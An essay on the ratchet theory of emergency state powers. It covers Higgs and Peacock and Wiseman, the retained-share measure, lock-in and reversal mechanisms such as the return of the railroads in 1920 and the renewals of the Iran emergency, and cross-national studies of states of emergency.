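# The ratchet of emergency state powers and the reversibility of state control

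## What it means for state control to persist or be reversed

The ratchet effect is the claim that state power grows in a crisis and afterwards falls back only part of the way. The name comes from a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Economists and historians have debated the claim since the 1960s, mostly in relation to wars and depressions. It is relevant to any proposal for a government to take temporary control of an industry, including the frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

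Whether state control lasts seems to depend a good deal on which control one means, and American history has examples of both reversal and persistence. The federal government took over the country's railroads during the First World War and gave them back after a little over two years, at 12:01 a.m. on March 1, 1920, the time Congress had set in the *Transportation Act of 1920*. But presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since one declared it on November 14, 1979, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extends it into a forty-eighth year.

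### The ratchet thesis

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, gave the thesis its usual form. In *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, Higgs (1985) divided each episode into five stages. Government grows at an ordinary rate in normal times, expands suddenly in a crisis, stays at its peak for a while, retreats, and then resumes ordinary growth from a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. Higgs drew this on a logarithmic scale, where a line's slope shows the growth rate, so normal times appear as straight lines with a hump between them.

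He insisted on four features of the drawing, each of which a critic can check. The expansion has to be large. The retreat has to be real, since growth in steps with no retreat is a different claim. After the retreat, the level has to remain above what ordinary growth would have produced by the same date. That gap has to last at least until the next crisis. If the actual line later falls to meet the one expected without the crisis, the extra expansion was temporary, however long it took to disappear.

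Higgs's diagram assumes that government was growing even without crises, and he did not argue that crises cause all of its growth. He also raised the stronger possibility that crises keep the ordinary growth going by breaking down resistance to it. For example, several scholars he cites thought that high taxes in the world wars accustomed citizens to paying the sums that later funded the welfare state.

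"Bigger" also has a particular sense here. Higgs meant the scope of the government's authority over economic decisions, and he distinguished this from the amount of money it spends. A government that fights a war by hiring soldiers at market wages has a larger budget but no new authority. One that drafts them has taken a new power over its citizens, and may spend less. (Higgs's explanation is that governments prefer commands because commands hide costs, and that the retreat stops short because people's beliefs about government have changed.)

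Peacock and Wiseman had already found a similar pattern in British public spending. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), they calculated that government spending rose from 9 percent of gross national product in 1890 to 37 percent in 1955. It rose in jumps, peaking during war or preparation for war and levelling off in between. In what they called the displacement effect, a crisis raises the level of taxing and spending that people tolerate, so spending settles at a higher level. Their claim was weaker than the image of a ratchet suggests, because they expressly declined to say that upheavals must produce lasting increases. Higgs's version has nonetheless become a general framework, and in 2025 Hall and Yonk introduced a symposium that extends it to areas they consider neglected.

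### The forms of state control

A government that wants influence over a firm has several ways to get it. In rough order of reach, they are:

- A voluntary commitment, which is a firm's promise to behave as the government has asked. No law stands behind it, and the firm can walk away at the price of a quarrel.
- Rules and permits. Owners and managers stay where they are, but the law forbids certain acts, or forbids them without a license. During the First World War, Higgs recounts, President Woodrow Wilson banned all gold exports except those that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury licensed.
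- Compulsory orders, which direct a firm to do some particular thing, such as filling military contracts before civilian ones. The War Production Board assigned priorities of this sort in the Second World War and also restricted civilian production.
- A shareholding. The state acquires some of an owner's rights, more or fewer according to the stake. When the U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms for wartime control of the railroads, it let the President buy their securities, stock included, and had the Treasury Secretary deal with them as a private holder would.
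- Temporary operation, in which the state runs a firm that somebody else owns.
- Ownership. Nationalization is the transfer of a private firm's ownership to the state, and privatization is the sale of a state firm to private owners.
- Secrecy. Classification is the legal restriction of information to people whom the government has cleared to see it.

Secrecy comes last because it can bind people who have no connection with the firm, and because it keeps from outsiders the facts they need to judge whether the control should end. The other forms are only loosely ranked, since a sweeping compulsory order can constrain a firm far more than a small shareholding does. Governments also combine the forms. Under the 1918 law, the President ran the railroads and could also set their fares, while the companies stayed subject to most existing law.

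### Four things that can come back

Reversal means that a government gives up a control it acquired, so that owners, managers or citizens can again do what they could do before. A single rule is fairly simple to reverse, because the legislature can repeal it or let it lapse. It is harder to reverse the state's takeover of a firm, because there are at least four things to restore.

Legal authority is the set of powers the state may use. It includes regulation, the rules that bind the firm from day to day, and emergency powers, which a government may use only during an exceptional situation or after declaring one. Possession means running the firm, and title means owning it. Working capacity is the firm's ability to do its job once state control ends, which depends on equipment, staff, customers and know-how.

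The railroads show that title, possession and capacity can change separately. *On the Transportation Act of 1920* (Joy, 2021) notes that ownership remained private while the government operated the lines. Possession passed to the government and later returned to the companies. Congress had tried to protect capacity from the start by requiring agreements under which each company would recover its property "in substantially as good repair" as before.

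The government kept some legal authority over the railroads after returning them. The 1920 act that returned the lines took away the President's special powers over their operation, fares and purchases, but it expressly preserved a 1916 provision that allowed him to seize transport systems in time of war. Harry Truman later cited that provision in an order reproduced in the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*. The provision survives, reworded, as the U.S. Code's *Control of transportation systems in time of war*. The 1920 act also expanded regulatory powers, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*.

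The 1920 act returned the railroads to their owners but kept some other transport in government possession. During the war the government had acquired boats and barges for the inland waterways. Congress transferred them to the Secretary of War and told him to keep the lines running, rather than ordering a sale.

An unused power is often harmless, but a later government can use it for a purpose that nobody had in mind when the legislature granted it. In 1917 Congress gave the President authority over dealings in gold and foreign exchange as a war measure. Higgs points out that in 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used this authority as the legal basis for closing the banks, his first step in taking the United States off the gold standard.

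A firm's capacity to operate independently may not return even when everything else does, and a statute cannot restore it by setting an expiry date. A state might sell all its shares in the firm and repeal every special law, yet the firm might still depend on the state because its engineers have left or the state is its only remaining customer.

### The retained share

To compare episodes it helps to have a number. The retained share is the part of a crisis-time increase in state control that remains afterwards, as a fraction of the increase:

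retained share = (after − before) ÷ (peak − before)

Suppose an index of state control stands at 10 before a crisis, 30 at the peak and 16 afterwards. Control rose by 20 points and 6 of them remain, so the retained share is 6 ÷ 20, or 30 percent. A share of zero means that control returned to its level before the crisis, and 100 percent means that the whole increase remained. The share is negative if the state ends up with less control than before the crisis, and it exceeds 100 percent if control keeps growing after the emergency.

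This simple version attributes everything that remains to the crisis, but control might have grown anyway. If the earlier trend would have carried the index from 10 to 14 by the later date, then 4 of the 6 remaining points would have arrived without the crisis, and only 2 of the 20 points, or 10 percent, are due to it. This calculation applies Higgs's third condition. His stronger version complicates the correction, because if past crises helped produce the trend, subtracting it removes part of the effect being measured.

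The British figures show how much depends on the trend. In the chapter *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, Peacock and Wiseman removed debt interest, war pensions, war damage compensation and all peacetime defense from government spending to test whether war-related costs explained the plateaus. The upward shifts remained, so those costs alone did not explain them. The remaining spending per head, at 1900 prices, was £2.0 in 1890, £3.9 in 1910 and £15.5 in 1950. Here are three ways to project it from 1910 to 1950 as if the wars had not happened.

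| Assumption about growth after 1910 | Projected spending per head in 1950 | Actual spending per head in 1950 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In step with actual national product per head | £5.1 | £15.5 |
| By the same number of pounds a year as in 1890–1910 | £7.7 | £15.5 |
| At the same percentage rate as in 1890–1910 | £14.8 | £15.5 |

The first assumption is closest to Peacock and Wiseman's own view that spending takes a roughly constant share of national product in settled times. It leaves about two thirds of the 1950 figure above the trend. The last assumption corresponds to the straight lines in Higgs's logarithmic diagram and leaves almost nothing above the trend. This does not refute the ratchet, because the last trend rests on a handful of early observations and assumes that spending would have continued to grow faster than national income for another forty years, as it did in the two decades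 before 1910. Still, whether these numbers show a large ratchet or none depends on the choice of trend. A retained share cannot be calculated for this series, because Peacock and Wiseman could not break down wartime spending satisfactorily and so had no peak to measure from.

The result also depends on the date chosen as "after." A measurement taken a year after the fighting stops will include controls that the government is still winding up, while one taken thirty years later will include the effects of later crises. A percentage also hides size, so a trivial power kept in full scores higher than a vast one of which the state kept a tenth. The index itself is the weakest part, because there is no natural unit for adding a license requirement to a seized factory. In practice, it is usually safer to calculate the share separately for spending, laws in force, or firms in state hands.

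A high retained share also does not mean that the state did wrong. The White House says it renews the Iran emergency because relations have not returned to normal and agreements made in 1981 are still being carried out. The number of renewals does not show whether that reason is sound.

### Why the kinds of evidence can disagree

Theories of the ratchet identify who gains from keeping a control and who could end it. Statistical studies look for lasting jumps in long data series. *The Displacement Hypothesis and Government Spending in the United Kingdom*, for instance, uses data going back to 1836 and finds four occasions on which displacement may have occurred. Legal records show when powers began, lapsed or were renewed. Histories of particular industries trace changes in possession and title, and declassification records similarly trace changes in the status of secrets.

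These sources can conflict without any of them being mistaken. When Congress in effect raised railroad workers' pay by statute in 1916, the companies bore the cost, so the law added little to federal spending even though it extended federal authority over a whole industry. A legal record would include the law. But a list of laws in force gives a dormant power the same weight as one that officials use every day, so it may overstate how much control the state has. Industry histories are better on what happened in practice, but they are selective because historians tend to write about the dramatic takeovers.

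Higgs has complained for years that fellow economists test his thesis on spending alone. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he takes an example of what they miss from the historian Godfrey Hodgson. Americans who served in government during the Second World War went back to their law offices and classrooms with a lasting taste for power and the contacts to exercise it. Budget data would not show this. The complaint seems fair, but in the 1985 article Higgs took it for granted, on the strength of evidence in his book *Crisis and Leviathan*, that the true scope of government follows the ratchet pattern, and went on to explain why. A reader who doubts the pattern needs measures that could have contradicted it, such as the date on which a power expired or an owner got a firm back.

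## Theories of why emergency control lasts or ends

A theory of the ratchet has to explain why a government in a crisis takes new powers when it could raise taxes and buy what it needs, and why it later gives back only part of them. Higgs treated these as separate puzzles. He argued that governments take new powers because doing so hides the costs, and that they keep some of them because beliefs have changed.

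### Higgs's account, step by step

The sequence starts with a public demand for action. In a war or a depression people want the government to do something at once, and they have less patience than usual for consultation and debate. Higgs cites Felix Frankfurter, later a Supreme Court justice, who complained in 1932 that people took any plea for deliberation as obstruction. Few outsiders know enough about the emergency to offer a plan of their own, so officials are freer than in normal times to act on their own preferences. (Higgs allows that those preferences may be public-spirited.)

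The government then has to obtain soldiers, steel and railroad cars without losing public support, which falls as costs rise. The costs of a government order are harder to count than taxes. Suppose an army needs a million recruits and would have to pay each of them $30,000 a year to volunteer. If it drafts them at $10,000, the budget shows $10 billion instead of $30 billion, and the draftees bear the other $20 billion. Price controls and priority orders shift costs to the suppliers of materials in much the same way. Justice Mahlon Pitney objected to this kind of cost shifting in 1917, when the Supreme Court upheld the law that had raised railroad workers' pay. He wrote in dissent that if the public need was so great, Congress could perhaps have met the workers' demands with public money.

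Defenders of command usually argue that markets are too slow and too risk-averse for a national emergency. Higgs answers that the resources evidently existed, since the government got them, and that society bears the full cost either way. This shows that buying the resources was physically possible, but it is a weaker reply to the objection about speed, because a government that has to outbid every other buyer of steel may get the same steel a year late.

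The third step is the growth of agencies and of groups that benefit from them. Higgs accepts that both resist cuts, but he thinks this explains too little. Politicians can become well known by attacking waste, as Senator William Proxmire did with his Golden Fleece Awards, so if a well-known subsidy goes unchallenged, most voters probably do not mind it. The self-interest of an agency's staff also does not explain why judges changed their reading of the Constitution.

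Court precedents are the fourth step. The railroad pay case of 1917 was an important precedent when the Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's moratorium on foreclosures in 1934. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote in the 1934 ruling that an emergency does not create power but "may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power."

The last step, and for Higgs the most important, is a shift in what the public accepts. He compares it to technological change, where a firm that adopts a new kind of machine learns to run that kind better and so buys more of it. Officials who allocate rubber and aluminum likewise get better at it, while people more or less stop learning how to make markets work better. Citizens notice that elections still take place and that the disasters conservatives predicted have not happened, and some people have benefited from the controls. Drawing on Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan*,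 Coyne adds in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* (2024) that repealing some of the controls reassures people who feared the government would keep them all.

Labor law is Higgs's best illustration. In 1918 the War Labor Board, a temporary body that settled disputes in war industries, supported workers' right to organize and bargain collectively. Congress wrote nearly identical provisions into the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 and, after the Supreme Court struck down that law in 1935, into the National Labor Relations Act. On this account, the wartime policy survived as an idea that politicians could take up again, even while it had no legal force.

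A crisis alone is not enough to start the process. In the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland's administration kept the gold standard despite severe political damage, because its members believed in it. Franklin Roosevelt's administration began to abandon the standard in 1933. Higgs suggests that wartime restrictions on gold had made this easier to accept, but he offers the idea as a hypothesis for historians to check in private papers and committee hearings. Such checks are very important to his theory because, as he admits, ideology is hard to observe directly and tends to be treated as whatever self-interest fails to explain.

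### Tolerated taxation

Peacock and Wiseman proposed a simpler mechanism. In settled times, citizens want more from the government than they are willing to pay for, so their idea of a tolerable tax burden limits spending. A war pushes taxes above that limit. By the time it ends, people are used to the higher taxes, so the government can reverse only part of the increase and spend the remaining revenue on things voters already wanted. Peacock and Wiseman also described an "inspection effect," in which the upheaval reveals neglected needs, as when army doctors examine recruits and find how many are unfit.

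In Peacock and Wiseman's account, people get used to a tax bill that everyone can see, while in Higgs's they get used to government commands whose cost most people never see. A higher tolerance for taxes could explain why a government keeps a large budget after a war, but it would not explain why the government keeps a licensing rule over an industry, because such a rule costs the treasury very little.

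### What locks a control in

A lock-in mechanism is anything that makes a control harder to end the longer it lasts. The main candidates are these:

- Staff and budgets. An agency loses people, money and political support when its program closes, and its own officials are usually the experts whom legislators consult about closing it. The FBI issued about 8,000 national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval, in 2000. In 2004, after the Patriot Act had taken effect, it issued 56,000.
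- Client firms. Higgs's example is the American arms industry, whose research and production still followed government decisions forty years after the Second World War.
- Precedent. Bradley (2013) describes the worry that rulings made under pressure could distort the law in normal times. Lawyers for the New Deal, for instance, relied on a 1921 decision that had upheld rent control in Washington, D.C., as an emergency measure.
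- Merged assets. Britain nationalized fourteen steel companies in 1967 and combined them. When it privatized the industry in 1988 it sold one company, since the original fourteen no longer existed.
- Lost private skills. A manufacturer that receives its aluminum by government order for ten years has little reason to keep buyers who know the market.
- Veto points, meaning people or bodies whose consent is needed to change the existing arrangement. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House could not muster the two-thirds majority to override him.
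- Blame. Austen Givens, in the Harvard National Security Journal's *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (2013), imagines a legislator who leads the repeal of an anti-terrorism law a week before an attack. Even if the repeal had nothing to do with the attack, voters would connect the two.

Beneficiaries can protect a program even when the law does not. Levinson and Sachs, two American law professors, point out that Congress is legally free to repeal Social Security, but the program created defenders who have fought off attacks on it. Such protection can take time to build. According to Econlib's encyclopedia of economics, the system began to have a major effect on federal spending only two decades after the 1935 act. A government can also attack the defenders. Levinson and Sachs describe how Republicans in Wisconsin used labor law to weaken the unions that helped fund their opponents.

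### What unwinds it

Several things work in the other direction:

- A return date in law. The railroads went back to their owners in 1920 at the minute Congress had set. Givens notes that letting a provision lapse takes almost no political effort, whereas repealing one can take a great deal.
- Surviving owners. The railroad companies still existed and still held title, so there was somebody to return the lines to.
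- Organized claimants. Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, observe that decolonization has often followed wars in which subject peoples demanded autonomy in return for their help.
- Fiscal pressure. In 1977 a British Labour government, which had no objection of principle to state ownership, sold part of its stake in the oil company BP to raise money.
- Courts. In 1924 the Supreme Court returned to the Washington rent law that it had upheld three years before. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law whose validity depends on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends.
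- A change of government. The French right won the election of 1986 and began selling companies that the left had nationalized in 1982.

American constitutional law includes the principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors," which *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) sets out to reassess. Under this principle, a later majority can repeal an emergency control, but it can also postpone the date on which the control is due to end. Administrations of both parties, for example, renewed the expiring parts of the Patriot Act.

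Courts can help emergency control last or help end it, and the rent case shows why Higgs may overrate emergency precedents. *Holmes on Emergencies* calls the New Dealers' attempt to build on the 1921 ruling "a massive failure." The Supreme Court rejected the emergency argument when it struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act in 1935. After 1937 the Court did uphold New Deal laws, but by weakening the ordinary constitutional limits. That change was probably more durable than an emergency exception, since it did not depend on a continuing emergency. Higgs can still argue that the Depression led to the change, but then it did so mainly by changing what judges and politicians believed, and precedent played a smaller part.

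### The arithmetic of renewal

Whether an emergency control lasts depends largely on who has to act for it to continue. If a power expires every year unless somebody renews it, and the chance of renewal is *p* each time, the power survives *n* renewals with probability *pⁿ*.

| Who renews, and the assumed chance each year | Survives 10 renewals | Survives 46 renewals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One official, 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
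| One official, 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| A legislature that must vote, 0.70 | 0.03 | Less than one in ten million |

Presidents had renewed the Iran emergency 46 times by November 2025, so the second column is realistic. A small difference in the yearly chance of renewal has a very large effect over decades. An official who renews 99 times in 100 would look much like one who renews 95 times in 100 in any given year, but the first official's power is about seven times as likely to last 46 renewals.

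The probabilities are assumptions. A legislature whose members fear blame for the next attack might renew as readily as a president, 99 times in 100. The model also allows only full renewal or expiry, though legislators often narrow a power when they extend it.

The simple model's most serious fault is that it treats each renewal as independent of the last. Suppose half of all powers deal with a permanent problem and are always renewed, while the other half have a 0.4 chance of renewal each year. The average chance of renewal in the first year is still 0.7, but about 50 percent of the powers last ten years, compared with 3 percent in the simple model. Habit can produce nearly the same result. If every power starts with a 0.3 chance of lapsing, and each renewal halves that chance as people get used to the power, about 51 percent last ten years.

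In the first version, the powers do not change over time, and the unneeded ones end early. In the second, each renewal makes the next more likely, which is a true lock-in. Survival figures alone would hardly distinguish the two, so a long record of renewals is weaker evidence for the ratchet than it looks. One would also need to know whether the original problem persisted.

### Is there a one-way mechanism?

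The best-known attack on the theory is a legal paper, Posner and Vermeule's *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They were responding to civil libertarians who want judges to enforce the Constitution as strictly in an emergency as at other times, partly because they believe powers granted in a crisis tend to stay. Posner and Vermeule object that ratchet theories lack a mechanism that lets powers grow but stops them from shrinking. If interest groups, officials and voters can expand a power, the same kinds of people can reduce it, and a theorist has to explain why they do not.

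Posner and Vermeule add that the theory makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to new powers. Citizens who knew that a temporary power would become permanent would presumably grant less. They also think that long-term changes in technology and population explain the rise of executive power better than emergencies do, and that believers in the ratchet ignore movements the other way, such as the growth of individual rights. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, a 2008 blog post defending his hypothesis, Higgs recalled that many economists had similarly told him that emergencies were mere outliers around a long-run trend.

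The point about trends weakens Higgs's argument less than the civil libertarians', because his definition already subtracts the growth that would have happened anyway. The point about foresight is partly right. Congress foresaw the problem with the railroads and required by law that they be returned to their private owners. But those who live with the result often never consented to it. Coyne notes that the young and the unborn never knew how things were before the crisis. Consent also means less if Higgs is right that command hides the costs.

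Posner and Vermeule's own later article supplies much of the mechanism they had found missing. In 2004 they agreed with Mark Tushnet, another legal scholar, that emergencies enlarge what is politically possible, and remarked that "it is always hard to change the status quo." Together, these points imply that change is easy in a crisis and hard in calm times, so decisions made in a crisis tend to stick. That would preserve any crisis decision, including one that reduced state power. It becomes a ratchet if crises mostly produce new powers, and the public demand for action in Higgs's first step is a reason to expect that.

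American legislative procedure adds a second asymmetry. If every member of the House votes, a bill granting the president a power needs 218 House votes and the president's signature. Taking that power back over a veto requires 290 House votes and two thirds of the Senate. The risk of blame also encourages officials to keep powers, since they rarely suffer for keeping a useless one.

These mechanisms make an emergency power harder to reverse but do not prevent reversal, and a return date or a solvent former owner can make it easier again. So Posner and Vermeule seem right to reject the general claim that emergency powers only accumulate, but wrong if they mean that no one-way mechanism exists. The theories establish that a control can outlast its crisis, and they indicate that this is likely when one official can renew it, when repeal needs the consent of whoever holds the power, and when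 the former owners are gone. They cannot establish how often this happens, because they do not weigh the factors that lock a control in against those that unwind it.

Posner and Vermeule also deny that a ratchet would necessarily be bad. They credit the Civil War with emancipation, and the Depression with Social Security and labor regulation. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats persistence as proof of abuse, though it also concedes that crises leave lasting changes. Some of their history is doubtful. They attribute the income tax to the First World War, but a commenter in an Econlib (2014) discussion of Higgs's work pointed out that the constitutional amendment allowing it came earlier. (The same discussion took up the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that Sweden acquired a large government without fighting in either world war, which is a question for statistics.)

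### Higgs's ideology

The economist Warren Samuels criticized *Crisis and Leviathan* on different grounds. He argued that a particular ideological view of law and the economy drives its explanation, and that the book misjudges how far economic command and control extends and neglects alternative explanations.

Higgs contrasts a market economy with a command economy, but private property and contracts also depend on enforcement by courts and police. The federal government regulated railroad rates long before Wilson seized the railroads. If state command was already present in 1916, the war partly changed who gave the orders and for whose benefit, and an index of state control that starts near zero will exaggerate the change. Higgs could reply that drafting a man still differs from enforcing a contract he signed. That seems right, so his ratchet argument still holds, though the effect is perhaps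 smaller.

Higgs's political sympathies are clear from his wording. He calls the government's defense of its policies "self-serving propaganda" and public tolerance of other people's subsidies "vulgar equity." But a writer's politics do not make a causal claim false, and Higgs discusses a rival explanation, the self-interest of agencies and their clients, at some length.

The charge is strongest where Higgs discusses learning. Higgs himself says that citizens who lived under wartime controls found some of their earlier fears groundless. He treats this as a step toward accepting too much government. But a reader with other politics could call it ordinary learning from experience, and say that the controls lasted because they turned out to be useful. Tushnet had made a related point, that an emergency gives people new information about a policy's drawbacks and achievements.

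If people kept controls because they had learned which ones worked, the failures should have disappeared soon after each crisis and the successes should have stayed. If lock-in was responsible, a control's survival should have depended much more on who benefited from it and who could block its repeal than on how well it worked. Higgs's 1985 article does not test these two explanations against each other, but it lists the kinds of records that might be used to do so, such as the reactions to each emergency measure and the lessons that people at the time said they had drawn from it.

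## Statistical studies of government growth and states of emergency

Researchers have mostly used two kinds of statistical study to measure how often state control outlasts a crisis. Some follow a government's spending over a century or more and look for jumps that lasted after a war or depression. Others compare states of emergency in many countries and look at what happened to rights and institutions afterwards.

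### Spending before and after wars

An old explanation for high spending after a war is debt. Adam Smith thought Britain could never raise enough in peacetime to repay what it had borrowed in wartime, so the interest became a permanent addition to the budget. Peacock and Wiseman took this explanation seriously because interest made up almost 30 percent of British government spending for a time after the First World War, but interest did not account for the upward shifts in spending that they found.

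The evidence for lasting shifts is weaker for civil spending, which excludes debt interest, defense and other war-related costs. The growth rates below come from their per-head figures for selected years, at 1900 prices.

| Period | Civil spending per head | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1890–1910 | £2.0 to £3.9 | 3.4% |
| 1910–1920 | £3.9 to £5.1 | 2.7% |
| 1920–1938 | £5.1 to £9.7 | 3.6% |
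| 1938–1950 | £9.7 to £15.5 | 4.0% |
| 1950–1955 | £15.5 to £15.3 | −0.3% |

Civil spending grew more slowly across the First World War than in the peacetime years before and after it. The Second World War fits the displacement effect better, because civil spending per head rose by 60 percent between 1938 and 1950 while national product per head rose by less than 2 percent. Even so, civil spending grew only slightly faster per year than it had between the wars.

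Later researchers used longer series and formal tests. Rasler and Thompson (1985), in *War Making and State Making*, studied spending and taxes in Britain (1700–1980), the United States (1792–1980), France (1815–1979) and Japan (1878–1980). They used intervention models, which first describe how each year's figure depends on earlier years and then estimate what a war added, so that ordinary drift is not counted as an effect of war. In a simple version, a war raises spending by *ω*, and a fraction *δ* of the effect carries over from each year to the next, so *ω* × *δᵏ* remains after *k* years. If *ω* is 10 points and *δ* is 0.5, 5 points remain after one year and about 0.3 after five. If *δ* is 1, the full increase is permanent.

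Rasler and Thompson found that most wars between states had temporary effects, while global wars, the largest and most intense ones, tended to produce abrupt and permanent increases in both military spending and spending unrelated to war. Some of these increases came before 1900, so the modern welfare state cannot fully explain them. Rasler and Thompson warned that the pattern did not hold everywhere. Global wars are also rare, so the evidence that the increases are permanent is based on a handful of events.

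The American economist Randall Holcombe was more doubtful. His paper *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (1993) examined U.S. federal spending since 1800 and found four apparent ratchets, at the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. Only the First World War and the Depression still stood out clearly after he adjusted for war-related spending and serial correlation. Serial correlation is the tendency of one high year to follow another, which makes a run of high years weaker evidence of a ratchet. Both remaining cases fell close to a lasting rise in the growth rate of federal spending early in the twentieth century, and Holcombe concluded that this change in trend was what needed explaining.

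These two studies are hard to reconcile on the Second World War, which was a global war. Holcombe's allowance for war-related spending may explain part of the difference. Peacock and Wiseman had warned that excluding all defense spending removes too much, because a government with a smaller army would probably have spent some of the money on something else. American defense spending stayed high after 1945, and whether that counts as a ratchet depends on whether it is attributed to the war or to the new rivalry with the Soviet Union.

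Holcombe's change of trend is also weaker evidence against Higgs than it first seems. In the stronger version of Higgs's argument, crises keep the ordinary growth of government going, so a faster trend after 1917 is roughly what he would expect. But industrial growth or wider voting rights could also have raised the trend, and a single change in one country is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

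British data suggest that spending can also shift without a crisis. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, found four lasting breaks since 1836 in the ratio of government spending to national product, only two of which coincided with major social upheavals.

### A retained share for the South African War

Peacock and Wiseman's table of selected years leaves out the peaks of both world wars but includes 1900, when Britain was fighting the South African War. That makes it possible to calculate a retained share, the fraction of a crisis-time increase that remains afterwards. The amounts are again in pounds per head at 1900 prices.

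| Spending | 1890 | 1900 | 1910 | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All government spending | 3.6 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 72% |
| Defense | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 26% |
| Civil spending | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | No retreat |

Civil spending accounts for most of the apparent ratchet in total spending. Total spending rose by £3.2, and £2.3 of the increase remained in 1910, of which £1.9 was civil spending. Civil spending grew steadily, by £1.0 in the decade before 1900 and £0.9 in the decade after. If civil spending would have grown anyway, only £0.4 of the £3.2, or one eighth, can be attributed to the war.

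A supporter of the displacement effect could argue that the war taught taxpayers to accept the tax rates that later funded civil programs. That may have happened, but we would then expect civil spending to grow faster after the war, and it did not. The figures are also rough because those before 1914 are five years apart. The true peak may not be 1900, and a higher peak would make the retained share smaller.

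### Sweden

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to Higgs by pointing to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Cowen added that many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and that government grew rapidly again in the 1970s although the 1960s had been prosperous and relatively calm.

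Bryan Caplan, another economist, had believed Higgs's account for more than a decade but abandoned it when he read this. He explained on Econlib that he returned to it after checking the budget figures. During the Second World War, the government's share of national product rose by about 25 percentage points in Sweden, compared with 35 in the United States. Sweden had paid heavily to stay out of the fighting, so it also faced a crisis. Caplan's source was the encyclopedia article *Government Spending*, in which Tullock admits at the end that economists do not really know why governments have grown.

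Cowen replied that the figures supported his position, because Swedish spending returned to its long-run trend after the war. Caplan answered that the trend itself had become steeper in the 1930s and that spending only partly retreated after the war. Another reader asked how anyone could know where to start drawing the steeper line, and called the Swedish evidence ambiguous.

That reader seems to be right. Caplan showed that Sweden is a poor example of a country without a crisis, but not that the crisis caused what came later. A wartime spike of 25 points would be compatible with any share of the increase remaining after the war. A proper test would need an otherwise similar country that had no wartime emergency, which would be hard to find in the Europe of 1940.

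Higgs's only contribution to the discussion was to complain that it had little to do with what he had claimed. His 2008 blog post, *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, answers such critics more fully. He describes the ratchet as a hypothesis about American history since the Progressive Era, the reform period of the early twentieth century, when the necessary ideology took hold. He objects to economists who reject it because it does not fit every country in every period. On that reading, Sweden is not a counterexample, but the hypothesis also cannot be applied to Britain or France unless somebody shows that the same ideas had taken hold there.

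Higgs often objects that budgets do not capture the scope of government power, and that objection applies here too. Holcombe has made a similar point about the nineteenth century, when federal spending was low but government may still have grown if regulation is counted. However, Higgs himself has reported that several conventional measures of government size follow the ratchet pattern in the twentieth century. Such measures should therefore also carry some weight when they do not support the hypothesis.

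### How long rights take to recover

Data on states of emergency come closer to measuring power. The economist Christian Bjørnskov and the law and economics scholar Stefan Voigt have produced the largest body of work on them. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2024) examines 850 emergencies around the world and how long each country took to regain its earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions. The tables listed in their *State of Emergency* indicate that they counted the years until the earlier level returned, and estimated separately how long increases in repression and declines in the rule of law and national income lasted.

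A fair share of countries returned to normal very quickly, but others took a long time, and some may never have returned. Recovery was slower where the constitution gives the executive more power during an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Introduction* to the book describes this in terms of incentives, with the return taking longer when there is more additional power to grab.

Bjørnskov and Voigt measure emergency powers with an index from 0 to 1, described in *This time is different?* (2021). Half of the index covers how easy it is to declare an emergency: who may declare one, who has to approve it, and how many kinds of event qualify. The other half covers the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, expropriating property or censoring the media. A score of 1 would amount to dictatorial power.

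The result is evidence against the simplest form of the ratchet, in which emergency powers never fully recede. It is also consistent with the theory that a control lasts longer when the person who holds it benefits from it and can block its removal. But a state that grants its president sweeping emergency powers may also have weak courts and a timid press, which could slow the recovery regardless of its constitution.

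The choice of baseline matters here, as it does for spending. If a country's civil liberties were improving before an emergency and later return only to their pre-emergency level, the country counts as fully recovered even though it has lost several years of progress. The index also covers only constitutions, so it omits the powers a president holds under ordinary statutes, which are very important in the United States.

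*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. This total includes emergencies that were declared improperly, exceeded their limits, or continued beyond the constitutional maximum, so at most 13 percent overstayed their legal term. The share that persisted for a long time could be higher, because the total would exclude an emergency that a government lawfully renewed for forty years.

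### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree*, by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2020), used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Lührmann worked at the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which rates political systems using assessments by more than 3,000 country experts.

This is a relative risk, so if the chance of erosion in an ordinary year were 2 percent, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 percent, and most democracies would still not erode that year. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version with the same countries and years, put it at 59 percent. Serious declines are also rare, which is one reason for caution. Lührmann and Rooney's Good Authority article on the 2019 results, *Trump declared a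 controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), reported only 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. It also reported that 86 percent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy.

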